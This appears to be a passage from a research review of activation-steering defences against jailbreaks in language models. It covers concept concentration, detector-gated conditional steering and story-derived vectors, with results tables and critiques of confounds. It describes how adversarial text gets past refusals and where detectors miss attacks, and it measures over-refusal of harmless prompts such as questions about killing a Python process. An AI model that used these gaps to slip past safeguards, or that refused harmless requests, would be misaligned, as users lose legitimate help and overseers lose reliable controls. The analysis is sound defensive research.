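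The theorem, as worded in the paper's first version, is too strong because it rules out an edit that is possible. Suppose an activation has two statistically independent numbers, one for harm and one for topic. Setting the harm number to its average removes all information about harm and leaves the topic number unchanged. The distortion is the variance of the harm number, which is less than the combined variance lost by setting both numbers to their averages.

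If a harmful concept overlaps with useful knowledge, removing the concept completely also removes some of that knowledge. Simai and colleagues accept this weaker claim too. Yang and colleagues plot activations in which the boundary between attacks and benign prompts is visibly curved, so a single direction would misclassify some prompts on either side.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, concept concentration, changes the training data. GPT-4o rewrites each response to reason about the request, list the concepts involved, and check whether any are unsafe before refusing or answering. They then fine-tune a model on these responses with methods that act on its activations. Naming the harmful concept should make the model represent it along fewer directions, which a linear edit can then reach. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they report that fewer attacks succeeded, including kinds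 absent from training, with little loss in mathematics and programming.

This avoids searching for a direction in a model that may not have a suitable one. But a model that learns to check every request for unsafe concepts might resist attacks better even if its representation of harm stayed as tangled as before. The proof that harm becomes concentrated assumes a model with separate outputs for the concept and the reply, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge their fine-tuned models lack. The new responses also depend on GPT-4o's judgement of what is unsafe, so if GPT-4o flags a harmless question because of an alarming word, the model learns the same mistake.

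### Conditional steering

To spare harmless requests, conditional steering adds the vector only if a detector judges the request harmful:

edited activation = x + k·w if the detector's score exceeds a threshold, otherwise x

When the detector does not flag a request, the answer is exactly what the unmodified model would have given. This is why the gates in the SAE experiments removed much of the damage to safe prompts.

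In exchange, the detector's errors become errors of the whole system. If steering makes the model refuse 95% of the harmful requests it is applied to, and the detector catches 80% of them, steering makes the model refuse only 76% of all harmful requests. The model responds to the 20% that the detector misses as it would have without steering. O'Brien and colleagues lost some refusals of unsafe prompts this way when they used a classifier to switch their refusal latent on and off.

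If the detector uses the same estimated direction as the edit, the original confound affects the detector too. In the running example, the harmless command scores higher than the harmful question, so with a threshold between the two scores, the edit would push the model to refuse the command but not the question. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of error in the gate of an earlier image method, which edits a patch of the picture only if the patch's activation lies far enough along the erasure direction. When Sonic was the character to erase and Snoopy was one to keep, the gate fired on 65% of Snoopy's activations and missed 21% of Sonic's.

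If the difference-of-means detectors that Schwarz tested had been used to decide when to steer, they would have triggered steering for most users with a legitimate request on a dangerous topic. A separate detector with better training data would do better, but it would still have to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic, which the steering vector failed to do.

### Vectors built from stories

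*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. It used a language model to produce far more matched prompts than people could write by hand. For each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, a person supplied a one- or two-sentence description. The model then invented a situation and wrote two stories about it, one for each side, in the same language and genre. With 1,000 stories per side, the difference of means was stable, and vectors from separate halves of the stories had a cosine above 0.99. All two million stories cost about $500.

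To test the vectors on safety, they attached adversarial text to harmful requests and looked for the features that this text shifted most. They then steered against those shifts only at the last token before the reply. An automatic judge scored each reply's harmfulness from 0 to 1.

| Model | Under attack | Steered with story vectors | Steered with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
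| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

On 100 benign prompts, the same steering caused no safety refusals in Llama or Gemma and a 0.6% safety refusal rate in Qwen. Few interventions on refusal have lowered harmful compliance this much with such small measured side effects.

The benefit varies a lot between models. In Qwen, random vectors achieved a third of the reduction, probably because the adversarial text works only if the activations are almost undisturbed. In Gemma, the attack rarely succeeded even without steering, and steering hardly changed its success rate. Scherbakov and colleagues also chose the vectors using the same harmful prompts they tested them on, which may exaggerate the benefit.

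The vectors may not represent harm, either. Among the features that the attack shifted most in Qwen were "refusing bioweapon assistance", with "providing bioweapon uplift" as its opposite, and "policy-bound refusal". Both stories in such a pair involve the same dangerous subject, and only the response differs, so the subtraction should cancel much of the harm and leave refusal. These vectors could therefore be well-made refusal directions. That would explain why they work, but their success would not show that they help a model recognise harm.

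Vocabulary is another possible confound. Word frequencies alone separated the two sides of a typical pair almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.986. When Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side in ten pairs, eight of the vectors kept a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original. Those eight vectors therefore don't depend on a few distinctive words, though they could still depend on hundreds of less distinctive ones.

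The low rate of false refusals was measured on 100 benign prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. These prompts did not resemble harmful requests, so the rate may be higher on harmless prompts that do. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score exceeds 1. A disguised harmful request scores 0.8, a harmless question about killing a Python process scores 0.7, and a request for a cake recipe scores 0. Steering that adds 0.5 to every score raises these to 1.3, 1.2 and 0.5. The model now refuses the harmful request and still answers the recipe request, but it also refuses the Python question. A test on everyday instructions would miss this false refusal.

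Li and Kasneci found that their corrected vectors raised the false refusal rate above the unsteered model's by at most 1.5 percentage points on Alpaca and 3.2 on XSTest, whose harmless questions sound dangerous. Scherbakov and colleagues report no test of the story vectors on questions like those in XSTest.
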